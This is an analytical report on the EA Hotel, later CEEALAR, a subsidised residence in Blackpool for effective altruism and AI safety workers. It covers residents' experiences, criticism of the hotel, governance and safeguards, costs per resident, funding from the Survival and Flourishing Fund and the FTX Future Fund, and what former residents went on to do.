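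Some of the hotel's supporters thought this demand was misguided. One observed that Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI with much less public justification. Another, Halffull, argued that the most promising opportunities are often the hardest to measure, since anything with obvious results will already have attracted funders. Open_Thinker answered that OpenAI had well-known backers and that Halffull, as a resident, was not impartial. Colbourn asked whether OpenAI still looked better per dollar, given that such organisations spent at least a thousand times as much as the hotel.

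Halffull's argument explains why a good project might lack measurements, but a bad one would lack them too. Open_Thinker was asking only for a forecast that could later turn out to be wrong, not for proof, and the hotel had no good answer. The case studies CEEALAR published in November were easier to understand than the formulas, but the managers had chosen the cases and did not add up their results.

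Part 2 never appeared. Colbourn said in October that he had put it off because Part 1 had been badly received, and that he wanted to do a thorough job but had more urgent things to deal with. Part 1 has 17 points on the forum's page about the hotel, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, the lowest score of the nine numbered fundraising posts; the next lowest has 44. In October the managers had planned to publish Part 2 as the ninth post, but the ninth, published in November 2020, was another list of outputs. CEEALAR had still not posted the calculation by March 2025.

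## Living and working in one building

Donors never got the second half of the calculation, but in January 2020 CEEALAR's *EA Hotel Fundraiser 8* showed them what life in the hotel was like in 100 pictures and about 1,000 words, followed by testimonials.

Residents helped themselves to breakfast, lunch and snacks from a buffet. Many worked side by side in the bar, some late into the night, but most finished work at 19:00, when they ate dinner together. The food was vegan, usually something like curry and rice. After dinner there might be a talk, a series of very short talks, or a discussion of an article everyone had received beforehand. On other evenings people played board games or poker, walked on the beach or went out to sing karaoke. Exercise classes in the bar ended when the keenest residents joined a nearby gym.

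Colbourn had expected the mood to be closer to a monastery than a party house. His original plan had no fixed quiet hours, but cleaners would come at set times at the weekend. One of the two large rooms might be for work and the other for socialising. By 2020, people were using the bar for both.

Staff ran the house, and a community and projects manager met residents to discuss their progress. Residents have since taken over the cooking, and the managers now keep more time for themselves. In early 2025 CEEALAR asked new residents to arrive between nine and six so that its managers could get enough sleep, and by 2026 it had also ruled out weekend arrivals. Residents can have a friend stay for £10 a night, and anyone unsure about applying can visit first.

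Colbourn had also considered hiring a full-time mentor and "morale officer", or a counsellor. In November 2025, CEEALAR still listed referrals to mental health support among its planned improvements for 2026. Friends in the house have provided some support, as they did for Linda Linsefors, but they aren't trained for it and they move out.

### What former residents report

The testimonials the hotel chooses are glowing. CEEALAR's 2025 appeal quotes a former resident who called the stay "utterly transformative in my impact journey". Someone who lived there for about six months after a year of covid isolation gave a more informative account in a forum comment half a year after leaving.

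This resident had made at least three close friends and met about 20 other people they would be happy to contact again. They also made four episodes of a German podcast about effective altruism in their first two months. With a friend, they worked out a system for holding each other to their plans. The resident credited it with more than five extra hours of focused work a week over the past year, or about 260 hours in total, roughly half of which came after they had left. But they were comparing themselves with earlier years, one of which they had spent largely alone, so part of the gain may have come from being less isolated.

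The resident's complaints were mild. Blackpool was "grimy and dull", especially in winter, and the rooms were less comfortable than home. The resident also found the hotel less stimulating when the group shrank over the summer, since the company depends on who else is staying there.

The absence of public accounts of an unhappy stay is only weak evidence that everyone left happy. The podcaster risked nothing by thanking the managers under one of the hotel's own announcements, but someone with a grievance would be criticising former housemates in a small movement where they might later want a job or a grant. CEEALAR now requires everyone to complete a survey at the end of their stay, which should reach people who would never post in public, but the answers go to the hotel.

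### Fifteen minutes of feedback a week

In the March 2019 discussion about why the hotel was short of money, a forum user called Kirsten argued that residents would get too little good feedback. She said people improve when somebody who knows the subject tells them every day or week what to do differently, but residents were working on unrelated projects and had good reason to be kind to each other. Kirsten wanted most of them to learn their field in a job or formal programme first. She would have worried less if the average resident had already spent several years with a mentor in that field.

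Alfrink replied that, as manager, he gave each resident 15 minutes of feedback a week. He accepted that this was probably less than an employer would give, and that a manager was unlikely to be an expert in each resident's subject. However, residents also commented on each other's drafts and took questions after their talks. He argued that the movement was short of mentors, and that letting people work things out for themselves was better than leaving them at home to wait for one.

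Fifteen minutes is about 0.6% of the 40 productive hours that residents reported working each week. For 20 residents, it already took five hours of a part-time manager's week, and an hour each would have taken half of a full-time job. Alfrink also cited the residents' average of 4.8 years of relevant work experience, but this doesn't quite meet Kirsten's condition, because a philosopher with five years in operations is still a beginner at machine learning.

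Kirsten thought a quarter of an hour with a non-specialist was better than what some doctoral students get, but much worse than what an ordinary job offers. Alfrink agreed that the hotel would be a mistake for someone who gave up a route to an influential post in a large charity. He gave two examples of people it would suit, a software developer who would otherwise drift away from the movement and a natural founder stuck in a second-rate master's degree. Kirsten replied that the developer could work on their project part-time until someone funded it, and the founder could join a start-up or a training programme for new charities.

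Another commenter had tried the first of these suggestions, working alone on a part-time project in a place with no effective altruism group. They largely failed because the isolation became too hard over time. They would rather have paid the hotel's £10 a day than looked for work in San Francisco or New York, where they had already tried and failed to get a job.

Kirsten was describing what residents ought to do, whereas the hotel had surveyed them on what they would have done otherwise. Fifteen of the 19 would have done the same work elsewhere, and the hotel probably gave them more feedback. Her objection applies best to the three who would have taken ordinary jobs or joined the civil service. It would also apply to anyone who might have looked for a job with a good supervisor if free board hadn't made it easier to go on without one.

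John Maxwell suggested countering excessive kindness by having residents anonymously write down the strongest criticisms they could think of for somebody's project, which someone would then read out for discussion. That might have produced franker comments, but it couldn't supply knowledge that nobody in the house had. The RAISE team overlooked the option of using existing readings even though it had detailed comments from Linsefors. In late 2025, CEEALAR was hoping to get mentors from partner organisations, which would address the lack of expertise more directly.

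### Self-study and low status

Anoneacommenter, the anonymous critic who had found the hotel's cost-effectiveness model incoherent, was harsher about how residents spent their time. The most common activity in the biographies was self-study, usually of something related to AI and often described vaguely. The critic wrote that a "more traditional" word for this was "unemployed". The critic also said that the hotel had accepted weak projects because demand was low, such as a mobile game and a novel about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But the critic knew some good people who had benefited from the hotel, and didn't necessarily believe every criticism they had listed.

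Alfrink replied that a house with 20 rooms could take some odd gambles, and that somebody ought to. One of the hotel's trustees added that a book by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had changed the whole movement, so people shouldn't sneer at novels. That argument shows the survivorship bias that Karnofsky warned about. The trustee made a better argument that the hotel would be able to choose more carefully because demand for rooms had been rising steadily.

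Seven of the 19 surveyed residents worked for EA organisations, so calling them "unemployed" was wrong. Whether the label was fair to the others depended on whether their studying produced results, which an outsider can sometimes check. Kris Gulati's distinctions, for example, came from a university that had no stake in the hotel. A list of online courses that someone has started is much weaker evidence, and the hotel published both kinds of evidence together.

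The critic thought all this made the hotel look like "quite a low status organisation", which people would avoid being linked to and would examine more harshly. In a later comment, Anoneacommenter said the problem could perpetuate itself, because donors could judge the hotel only by its first residents, who had faced little competition for places and so were probably the least impressive it would ever have. The critic advised the hotel to explain what the best of them had achieved and why they couldn't have done it elsewhere. The hotel did this eight months later, in its case studies.

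Alfrink said he would rather assume that people in the movement were above caring about status when the stakes were so high. When another commenter insisted that they cared a great deal, he agreed, but refused to let it affect his own behaviour more than necessary. For the same reason, he wouldn't press residents to give £5 each to make the fundraiser look popular. The trustee argued that if low status was keeping donors away, the hotel was more neglected and a donation would do more good. That argument works only if the low status is undeserved, since neglect is no reason to fund projects that donors have correctly judged to be weak.

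Low status also matters to residents when they leave. In 2018 a commenter who liked the idea of the hotel imagined people treating it as a last resort, because a future employer might think it looked like a cult. MIRI mentioned the hotel publicly when it hired Rafe Kennedy, which suggests that at least one AI safety employer didn't mind. Employers outside the movement might react differently.

### Turning inward

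Colbourn shared the worry about cults, and in the same 2018 announcement he named the less dramatic danger of "ideological nepotism", a phrase he credited to David Krueger. It means rewarding people just for holding the right values and "knowing the right memes". He thought some of this was unavoidable in any community with shared beliefs, and hoped that awareness would help. But he required past involvement and references, which would favour people who already fitted in.

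The hotel did get the visitors he was counting on to prevent insularity, and CEEALAR described events that filled the building. However, AI safety events mostly bring in more people interested in AI safety. Judging by the photographs, residents' contact with the rest of Blackpool mostly involved pubs, pool tables and the beach.

CEEALAR's admission rules have become less open to outsiders. In early 2025, it accepted paying guests who weren't working on its causes. By 2026, it described these paid places as for "aligned individuals" who valued the mission, and it assessed all applicants partly on how well they would fit the community. Shared aims make a house easier to live in, but they also make residents less likely to question whether a project is worth doing.

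Turnover provides some protection against the hotel becoming like a cult, because few people can stay for more than a year. The hotel's critics in the 2019 discussions complained about weak projects, poor presentation and management, but none described anything like a cult.

### The Manchester house

The critic, Anoneacommenter, also wrote that Colbourn had tried to set up a group house in Manchester for rationalists, members of a movement about clearer thinking that overlaps with effective altruism. According to the critic, the house had "spectacularly imploded", and although this was mostly other people's fault, it raised legitimate questions about Colbourn's personality and judgement.

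Colbourn replied that it was "most definitely not my project". He had moved into the original rented house with the organiser and a couple of others, and had later bought a house and offered it as a shared space. The Alignment Forum group page *Kernel Project (Manchester, UK)* also lists someone else as the organiser, so the critic was wrong about whose project it was. Another commenter thought its failure should count against its founder rather than Colbourn.

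Colbourn lived with the group, his name was on the tenancy and the bills, and they had hoped to use the house he bought. The group broke up in a dispute over rent and bills, and the two sides publicly gave conflicting accounts of who owed what. Those accounts don't establish who was right, so they are poor evidence of whether he is fit to run a hotel. The dispute does show how an argument about bills can end friendships and a shared project when a few housemates are also friends and collaborators.

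### Home, colleagues and money in one place

These ties are even closer at the hotel because the landlord is also the funder. A resident who falls out with a colleague will still see them at dinner, whereas someone in an ordinary job can go home in the evening. If the hotel ends a resident's stay, they lose their room, meals and workplace on the same day, and someone from abroad may have nowhere else to live in Britain.

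CEEALAR's staff keep assessing residents outside working hours, which CEEALAR presents as a strength of the model. CEEALAR also offers to support residents' emotional wellbeing. A resident who is depressed and getting little done therefore has to decide whether to confide in the people who will judge their next application to stay.

These applications have become harder. Under its earlier *Extension Policy*, CEEALAR asked for little at first and more later, but it asks for results from the start under the 2026 version, *Extend Your Stay*.

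| | Earlier rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| First stay | Up to 90 days | Up to six weeks |
| First extension | A good fit with the community, not disruptive | A good fit, clear evidence of output and a plan with milestones |
| Second extension | Productive work, preferably much better than the likely alternative | Measurable progress, well beyond the likely alternative |
| Third extension | Planning the next step | Already taking the next step, with signs of outside interest |
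| Usual limit | One year | One year |

Residents must apply for an extension at least two weeks before they are due to leave, so someone on a six-week stay has about four weeks to settle in and produce work to show. Their application must include links to their work and figures such as page views or karma, although CEEALAR tells applicants that it cares about their impact, not their forum karma. Assessors also consider whether someone else could make better use of the room.

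The short first stay limits the damage from a bad match for both the resident and the hotel, and someone who has lived in Blackpool for only six weeks has probably not given up much elsewhere. Residents are also less likely to become dependent on free board under the one-year limit than under the original two-year limit. But both limits allow exceptions, and a resident who needs an extension soon after arriving has a strong reason not to cause trouble.

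The requirement to fit in adds to that pressure. A house of 20 people needs some way to refuse another three months to someone who makes everyone miserable but has broken no rule. But staff could use the same requirement to turn down a resident who had complained about them, and the resident might never know the real reason. Thinking that staff might do this is enough to keep residents quiet, even if it never happens.

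### The code of conduct and its gaps

CEEALAR's *Code of Conduct* applies to residents, staff, volunteers, contractors and trustees, both in the building and at related social events. It prohibits discrimination, slurs and harassment, which includes intimidation, inappropriate physical contact, unwelcome sexual attention and sustained disruption of people's work or meals. Residents should explain to each other what they find offensive and give people the benefit of the doubt, but anyone told to stop prohibited behaviour must do so at once. Staff and trustees can take whatever action they think appropriate, including expulsion without a refund.

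Anyone with a complaint can take it to a member of staff or a trustee, or send an email. A resident with a complaint about a manager can therefore go directly to a trustee. But the code provides no contact outside the hotel, no appeal and no promise of confidentiality. It has no specific rule on relationships between staff and residents, and doesn't bar the subject of a complaint from helping to decide whether to extend the complainant's stay. Unlike an employee who can go home, a resident has to wait for the outcome in the building where they also work.

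Colbourn had planned two other protections in 2018. A contract would oblige the hotel to provide residents with a room and food, so that they would not suddenly lose them, and a residents' representative would sit on the board. The contract could protect residents if a manager changed their mind, but not if the hotel ran out of money, as it nearly did in October 2019. The later rules leave decisions about extensions to managers or staff, advisers and sometimes trustees, with no mention of a residents' representative.

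In early 2025, CEEALAR's most independent safeguard was having the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team vet all applications before residents arrived. The team handles complaints about people's conduct in the movement, so it may know about behaviour elsewhere that a hotel manager would never hear of. It can't warn the hotel about someone nobody has reported, and vetting does little for a resident whose problem is with the staff.

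Little is known about actual incidents. In November 2025 the commenter gergo acknowledged under CEEALAR's appeal that combining a home with a workplace could lead to "tricky interpersonal dynamics", but knew of no serious problem and said the living and working areas were so well separated that they "might as well be in different buildings". In 2020 residents had been working in the bar late into the night, so the arrangement had probably changed by 2025. Separate rooms help with noise and sleep, but residents still live and work with the same people.

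gergo had visited the hotel several times and disclosed being a friend of its new director. A visitor is unlikely to hear about a complaint that staff have handled in confidence. The only internal matter that surfaced in the 2019 funding dispute was the unexplained staffing issue, and Julia Wise didn't think anything had gone badly wrong. A yearly count of complaints, with a note on who dealt with them, would be better evidence than either person's impression, though in a house of 20 even a count might give somebody away.

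## 2020 to 2024: a charity gains and loses its main donor

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered the hotel on 3 June 2020 as the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research. In 2019, a few donors had promised money on the condition that it became a registered charity. Registration also brought tax relief. The Commission's *Governance Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* lists the hotel as eligible for Gift Aid, under which the government adds 25p to each pound a British taxpayer gives.

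To qualify, the hotel had to present itself as an educational project. The Charity Commission's *Governing document Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* lists its main legal purposes as advancing learning and research in all academic fields by providing free or subsidised accommodation, and promoting the study of how charities can use their resources efficiently. Both are broad enough to cover AI safety research, though neither mentions AI. Colbourn's original offer had been slightly wider, and CEEALAR announced that it would no longer subsidise people who were "earning to give", which means taking an ordinary job to donate much of the salary.

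The managers had chosen the new name in January 2020, while they were still applying. They mainly wanted to make it obvious that the project was a non-profit, because people associate "hotel" with business. Their lawyer liked the name, but most commenters on the forum found it hard to spell, pronounce or remember.

A commenter called Jonas had a more serious objection. He thought the hotel posed some risk to the movement's reputation, and that people would keep calling it the EA Hotel if the official name was too awkward. He suggested Athena Hotel or Athena Centre, and noted that a charity's public name can differ from its legal one, as the charity evaluator GiveWell's does. The managers found his suggestions too generic and wanted a name that described their work. In June 2021 they asked the forum for names again, received 62 comments and kept the one they had. The old name lasted, as Jonas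 had predicted, and more than two years after the change a funder's grant list still identified the charity as "formerly the EA Hotel".

### Who owned it and who ran it

Colbourn had bought the building himself and always meant to give it to the charity, which he seems to have done by October 2022. The charity's filed accounts, collected on the Open Charities website as *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, list a building worth £135,000 at the end of that month and a reserve of the same amount, which suggests a gift rather than a purchase. Colbourn still owned the building next door. He oversaw its renovation, which raised the hotel's capacity from 14–18 residents to about 30 during 2023, and had donated this second building by August 2024.

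Giving away the buildings reduced the charity's dependence on Colbourn, but he kept a great deal of control. He chaired the three-member board of trustees and was also executive director, so he helped supervise his own work. The other two founding trustees, Florent Berthet and Sasha Cooper, stepped down in November 2023, and Dušan Nešić and Kyle Smith replaced them.

The balance sheets for October 2022 and October 2023 both include a debt of £89,649 on a "directors' loan account". The lender was probably Colbourn, who had paid most of the early bills. Yet the trustees wrote in both years' reports that the charity had no debts. In October 2022 it had £88,890 in cash and cryptocurrency, slightly less than it owed on this account. The trustees said their reserves equalled six months' running costs, but that was true only if the lender didn't ask for repayment. The independent examiner who checked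 the accounts reported no material concerns.

The trustees were more open about a weakness in their payment controls. Their policy required two people to approve large payments, but in 2023 the bank's system let one person approve them using two devices. By August 2025 they had an account with another bank, but one person could still get around the rule by splitting a large payment into several small ones. They said they had not found a bank that offered the controls they wanted.

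### The pandemic and a summer closure

The hotel lost residents during the pandemic but stayed solvent. In their 2021/22 report, the trustees mention the pandemic only to say that they met their aim of raising occupancy afterwards. The first accounts, for the period ending in October 2021, show income of £214,224 and spending of £211,632. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* has no earlier figures, so this period may cover up to the first 17 months after registration.

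Building work then interrupted the recovery. The hotel took no new residents from mid-May to the end of July 2022, and only a limited number lived there for the rest of that financial year. From March to August 2023, it was about 80% full, which was the trustees' target because they wanted to keep some rooms free for promising people who applied at short notice.

### How the hotel chooses residents

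The community manager or any one trustee can approve a stay of up to 30 days. For longer stays, the community manager or a trustee interviews promising applicants by video, and a committee of trustees, advisers and the community manager receives a report on each one. The committee scores the proposed work against donating the cost of the stay to GiveDirectly. The trustees and advisers assessing the application decide by majority, but any trustee can veto it. If a trustee or adviser contests the result, the trustees discuss the application further and make the final decision.

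Suppose someone wants to study AI safety for six months at £1,100 a month, costing £6,600 in total. A score of 1 would mean that the committee expects the work to do as much good as giving £6,600 to GiveDirectly. If the committee sees a 5% chance of a result worth £200,000 in such donations, and a 95% chance of nothing useful, the expected value is £10,000 and the score is about 1.5. The applicant would get in if there were plenty of space, because the bar is then 1. But the bar rises as the rooms fill up, and the same applicant would not get in if the bar had reached 2.

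If the committee had put the chance of success at 3% instead of 5%, the expected value would be £6,000 and the applicant would fail even the lowest bar. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance, so the score mainly gives assessors a common scale for comparing their guesses.

Raising the bar as rooms fill makes sense because an extra resident costs much less when there are empty rooms. The hotel has to pay for staff and insurance anyway, so turning someone down saves little more than food and a stipend, which came to about £213 a month in Colbourn's 2018 budget. Even after inflation, six months of both would cost less than £2,000, and the applicant with a 3% chance would then score more than 3. A bar based on the average cost is therefore too strict for a half-empty hotel, although CEEALAR calls that bar fairly low.

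How selective the hotel can be also depends on how many people apply. CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* reports that the hotel hosted 60 residents that year. If about 20 were there at a time, as the managers told donors, the average stay was about four months. To keep 24 of the 30 places filled, which was their target, the managers would then need six new residents a month. In July 2024 they were aiming for between 5 and 12 good applications a month. Even if they got 12, they would have to accept half of them.

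In the year to October 2024 the hotel was only 56% full, partly because it was short of money for some of that time. Demand had stayed as low as Colbourn expected in 2018, and the hotel was still looking for more applicants.

### Why a place costs more than it did in 2018

Colbourn's 2018 budget was £475 per resident per month, less than half the later figure of just under £1,100. Both figures cover roughly the same expenses (food, cleaning, management, bills and a stipend), and neither includes the price of the building.

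Inflation explains only part of the difference. The Office for National Statistics' consumer price index rose by about 23% between 2018 and 2023, and by a little under a third between 2018 and September 2025. Inflation alone would have raised £475 to about £585 in 2023 and £625 in 2025.

In late 2023 CEEALAR told potential donors that supporting each resident cost £625 a month, based on monthly costs of £12,500 and an average of 20 residents. The accounts suggest the £625 figure was too low.

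| Basis of the estimate | Monthly spending | Residents | Cost per resident per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 budget | £7,600 | 16 | £475 |
| 2018 budget at 2023 prices | About £9,400 | 16 | About £585 |
| Managers' figure, late 2023 | £12,500 | 20 | £625 |
| Accounts for the year to October 2023 | About £16,300 | 20 | About £820 |
| The same accounts with fewer residents | About £16,300 | 15 | About £1,090 |

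The hotel usually has 15 to 20 residents, so £1,100 is a fair estimate for the lower end. The managers may have left out repairs, which cost £22,056 in the year to October 2023. But even without repairs, the cost would have been about £725 per resident with 20 residents.

Staff costs were the biggest reason for the increase. Wages and pensions came to about £86,000 that year, or 44% of all spending. Colbourn had budgeted about £30,000 for staff in 2018, equivalent to £37,000 at 2023 prices. Commenters had warned him that £20,000 was too little for a manager. The hotel later advertised for an operations manager at £31,286 to £35,457 a year, so part of the increase reflects what it costs to hire a manager.

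Energy was another reason. Light, power and heating cost £21,828, 54% more than the previous year. But the accounts list only £2,994 in stipends for the year, whereas the 2018 budget allowed almost £25,000. Some stipends may be recorded under another heading. If not, residents received far less spending money than Colbourn had intended, even though each one cost donors more.

### Four years of income

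By 2021 the hotel was raising much more than in 2019, when its public appeals had brought in about £36,000 by early November. Most of the increase came from a few large grants. The table combines the charity's accounts with grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which became its largest donor.

| Year to 31 October | Income | Spending | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (possibly 17 months) | £214,224 | £211,632 | Jaan Tallinn ($61,000) and Jed McCaleb ($21,000), through SFF |
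| 2022 | £154,647 | £132,763 | FTX Future Fund, almost certainly about £99,000 |
| 2023 | £184,507 | £196,162 | Jaan Tallinn ($224,000), through SFF |
| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund |

The accounts for 2022 include £99,306 in grants from an unnamed source, almost certainly the FTX Future Fund. By then the trustees had listed only two foundations as donors, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, and SFF's second grant arrived in the following financial year. The FTX Future Fund gave away money connected with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's best-known supporters.

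FTX collapsed in November 2022, badly damaging the effective altruism movement's reputation. The hotel's trustees condemned Bankman-Fried and his inner circle, and reported the FTX grant to the Charity Commission as a serious incident. They planned to follow developments for six years before assuming that the money was safe, presumably in case FTX's creditors tried to recover it. The hotel had only £80,477 in cash at the end of October 2022, so repaying the grant would have left it with no cash.

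### How SFF became the largest donor

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and has them assessed, and wealthy donors then provide most of the money. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave the hotel $82,000 through SFF's first round of 2021, and Tallinn gave another $224,000 through the second round of 2022.

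The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) describes how six assessors made the choices in that round. For each applicant, an assessor estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at different grant sizes. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a hotel open, while the next $100,000 would only pay for improvements. A computer program cycles through the assessors, allocating some of the money at each turn according to that assessor's estimates. The assessors discuss the results and revise their estimates. The donor decides how much weight to give each assessor and can adjust the final grants.

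This method favours projects that excite at least one assessor, even if the others are not excited. That suited the hotel, whose supporters argued that its value lay in a few unlikely successes. In 2019 the hotel had needed to persuade a fund's managers that it was a good choice overall, whereas at SFF one enthusiastic assessor with enough influence could secure a grant. But the assessors change regularly, so a grant in one round did not guarantee another.

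At the exchange rate in the hotel's accounts, $224,000 was worth about £184,000, almost exactly the hotel's total income for the year to October 2023. SFF's two rounds together provided about 44% of everything the charity had raised since registering. The money made the hotel more secure in the short term, but almost as dependent on Tallinn as it had once been on Colbourn.

### Refused in 2023

In the second half of 2023 the hotel applied again and got nothing. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the successful applicants but gives no reasons for refusals. A lack of money is unlikely to explain the refusal, because SFF's assessors recommended about $9.2 million in grants that round, close to the roughly $9.5 million in the round when the hotel had succeeded. Another programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended $9.6 million at the same time, also mostly from Tallinn.

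Competition may have increased, because the collapse of FTX had left many projects looking for a new funder. The new assessors may also have been less impressed by the hotel. Strong support from one assessor is enough for SFF to fund a project, so a refusal suggests that none of the six thought the hotel a better use of the money than the projects that received it. That is more discouraging than losing a majority vote, although the assessors may still have thought the hotel was good.

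Tallinn still funded related work. Lightspeed Grants recommended $30,000 for a project listed as "Colbourn AGI Moratorium", almost certainly Greg Colbourn's campaign to halt the development of AI that matches human abilities. Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that hosted effective altruism events, received $275,000 from SFF before the assessors had finished, although Lightspeed eventually recommended only $76,000. The hotel received no such early grant.

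### Less than four months left

By November 2023 the hotel had less than four months of funding left. CEEALAR (2023) told supporters that its existence was at risk, and Colbourn offered to match donations up to £25,000. If others gave that much, the total of £50,000 would keep the hotel open until the end of May, long enough to apply for funding again.

A reader asked what would happen to Colbourn's money if donors didn't give the full £25,000. Colbourn put the chance that he would still give enough to reach May at 90%, falling to 65% if too few other people showed that they thought the hotel worth supporting. He said he didn't want to be the only person who thought so.

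Donors usually take a matching offer to mean that their own gift will unlock an equal amount. But most of Colbourn's money was likely to reach the hotel whether or not others gave. He made the offer to find out whether anyone else valued the project, and his candid reply made this clear to donors before they gave. As in 2019, the founder was the person most likely to step in when an institution turned the hotel down.

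The appeal raised enough from former residents and other supporters to keep the hotel running for several months, and residents took over some of the daily chores so that the managers could spend more time raising money. By April 2024 the hotel had just over a month of funding left. An emergency grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund then covered its costs until the end of the year.

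The EA Infrastructure Fund later paid for another full year. Its predecessor, the EA Meta Fund, had rejected two proposals from the hotel in 2019. The Infrastructure Fund had never given the hotel a grant either, so in late 2023 the hotel's managers had publicly asked the fund whether it saw any role for subsidised housing. In July 2024 CEEALAR (2024) announced that it had enough money for about a year and a half. It credited experienced members of the movement with helping to improve the hotel and explain its value to funders.

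In their report for that year, the trustees also thank SFF for a grant, but SFF's full list shows no grant to the hotel in 2023, 2024 or 2025. It may have been a "speculation grant", an early payment that SFF makes to some applicants before it finishes assessing them. Many of the speculation grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) were only $10,000 or $20,000, which would have covered the hotel's costs for a month at most.

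### The "AI Winter" of 2024

In the same update, the managers announced that they would focus their recruitment and events on AI safety from September until the end of 2024, but would still consider applicants working on other causes. They called the programme "AI Winter", a joking reference to the term for periods when interest in AI research and funding for it fall.

In July they admitted they had few definite plans. They asked supporters to suggest workshops and hackathons, give talks or mentor residents. One idea was to bring in tutors from ARENA, a technical training course for people entering AI safety, to coach residents learning the same skills. That could have provided the expert feedback that critics had found missing in 2019.

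AI safety and existential risk had already accounted for about 45% of residents' time in the hotel's first 17 months, so the change was smaller than it sounds. But it brought the hotel closer to the interests of its current funders. A fund devoted to AI safety had just saved it from closing, and SFF, its former main donor, also spent heavily in that field. The managers didn't say that funding influenced their decision, and they may have made the same one anyway.

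To use their empty rooms, they also offered the building to organisations running events for up to 20 people, and let them pay what they could afford. ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, had already held events there while the hotel's future was uncertain. Wytham Abbey, a competitor, had closed by then and donated some of its equipment. The hotel also began to advertise more clearly for paying guests, called patrons, who didn't need to work on a relevant cause or report what they had achieved.

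In August 2024 the charity had more than a year's running costs in the bank, and the trustees planned to invest some of the money to protect it from inflation. By the end of October the charity was down to 12 months' costs. The trustees dropped the plan because the surplus had lasted only a few months.

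## What later residents did and how it was measured

In 2023, when the hotel appealed for money on the crowdfunding site Manifund, a commenter called Renan Araujo asked how many worthwhile projects had come out of it that would not otherwise have happened. Answering for Colbourn, CEEALAR's operations manager apologised for having so little data. The hotel had lost touch with many former residents during the pandemic, when staff also kept changing. Of the roughly 200 past guests it knew something about, the manager thought at least half were still working on effective altruism's causes. The manager also thought that at least a third of those could not have done so without the hotel, and that about ten had high-impact jobs.

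If those estimates are right, at least 33 people were working in the movement because of the hotel. It had spent roughly £600,000 by then, not counting the purchase of the building. That is about £18,000 per person, or £60,000 per high-impact job, which would be cheap if these people went on to do many years of useful work. But the estimates were the manager's guesses about what people would have done without the hotel, given in reply to a question on a fundraising page.

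The hotel had fewer residents during the pandemic, averaging 11 from November 2019 to October 2020, down from 17, according to CEEALAR. They produced 56 forum posts, or one for every 73 person-days, compared with 46 by earlier residents, or one for every 165. But Justin Shovelain, who worked with a research group called Convergence, wrote or directed 19 posts in that period, and the hotel's list gives an 80% chance that they would have appeared anyway. Another resident, Derek Foster, worked on a paper in *Clinical Infectious Diseases* about deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up the development of covid vaccines. The list gives a 70% chance that this would have happened without the hotel.

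The number of residents then recovered to 60 in 2023 and 66 in 2025 up to 20 November. CEEALAR has put the average stay at four to six months. With about 20 people in the house at once, 66 residents in less than 11 months averages just over three months each. If about 20 of them were already living there in January, the average rises to about four and a half months, which fits CEEALAR's figure.

The hotel estimated that, at any one time in 2023, between a third and a half of its guests were working on AI safety. CEEALAR's *Our Alumni*, a web page on residents since January 2023, describes the projects of 23 people. About 11 were studying or working on AI safety or a closely related subject. Others were exploring careers, helping charities or planning for global food shortages. The page is at best a rough guide to what residents did, because they choose whether to appear on it.

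### How a stay is supposed to lead to impact

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities will produce the results it wants. The hotel rewrote its own in late 2023 to concentrate on global catastrophic risks, which could do serious harm worldwide, such as a pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. It aims to choose early-career people who want to reduce these risks but lack the money, contacts or surroundings to do so. The theory is that free board and company let them work more and meet collaborators, so they move into better jobs or start organisations. This makes the workforce larger and more capable, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

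Some evidence suggests that the hotel finds people with few other options. A commenter from Orthogonal, an AI alignment group that launched at the hotel, told CEEALAR about a young person who had escaped "prior dependence" by moving there and was starting to become productive. The manager's estimate that a third of those still in the movement had no alternative also supports this, though it implies that most of them did have one.

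The effects of contacts are easier to trace. Morgan, a former resident, heard about a large grant only because everyone at the hotel was applying for it, and won it for work on the global food system. This helped Morgan, but the funder would presumably have given the money to another applicant if Morgan hadn't won, so the world gained only if Morgan used it better than that applicant would have.

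Several residents also made career changes that outsiders can check. Bryce, who had run a film-making business, received funding in 2023 to manage a project that supports the AI safety field. Sam co-wrote a paper that a workshop at a major AI conference accepted, but was in AI Safety Hub's summer research programme at the time, so the residential hub and the programme share the credit.

Onicah's case is unusual because the same outside judges assessed her before and after her stay. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, had turned her down before she came to Blackpool. After six months there she applied again and passed every stage, though she was still waiting for the final decision when she wrote her testimonial. People often do better on a second attempt, but she also credited her research at the hotel. In the same six months she started a YouTube channel and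 a coaching career, which are harder to connect with catastrophic risks.

Nobody has shown that any of this made a catastrophe less likely, and hardly any organisation in the field could show it. It can even be unclear whether the work raised or lowered the risk. The operations manager listed an engineer at Google DeepMind, an assistant at Anthropic and a contractor for OpenAI among the examples of success, but did not say whether all three worked on safety. These companies are building the kind of AI whose development Colbourn's own campaign wants to halt.

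### ML4Good

In December 2025, a reader asked for a project that had depended on the hotel. One of the people who wrote the appeal named ML4Good, which runs short, intensive courses in machine learning and AI safety. CEEALAR considered ML4Good the organisation on which the hotel had plausibly had its largest counterfactual effect.

Two residents, Nia and George, met at the hotel and decided to bring the course to Britain. One had worked in banking and the other in technology, and both had only volunteered in effective altruism. In October 2023 they won a grant to launch ML4Good UK, as CEEALAR told potential donors soon afterwards. The hotel housed them while they set it up and later provided a venue. One of the UK organisers later co-founded ML4Good as an independent organisation. By December 2025 it had an 18-month grant to run 18 courses.

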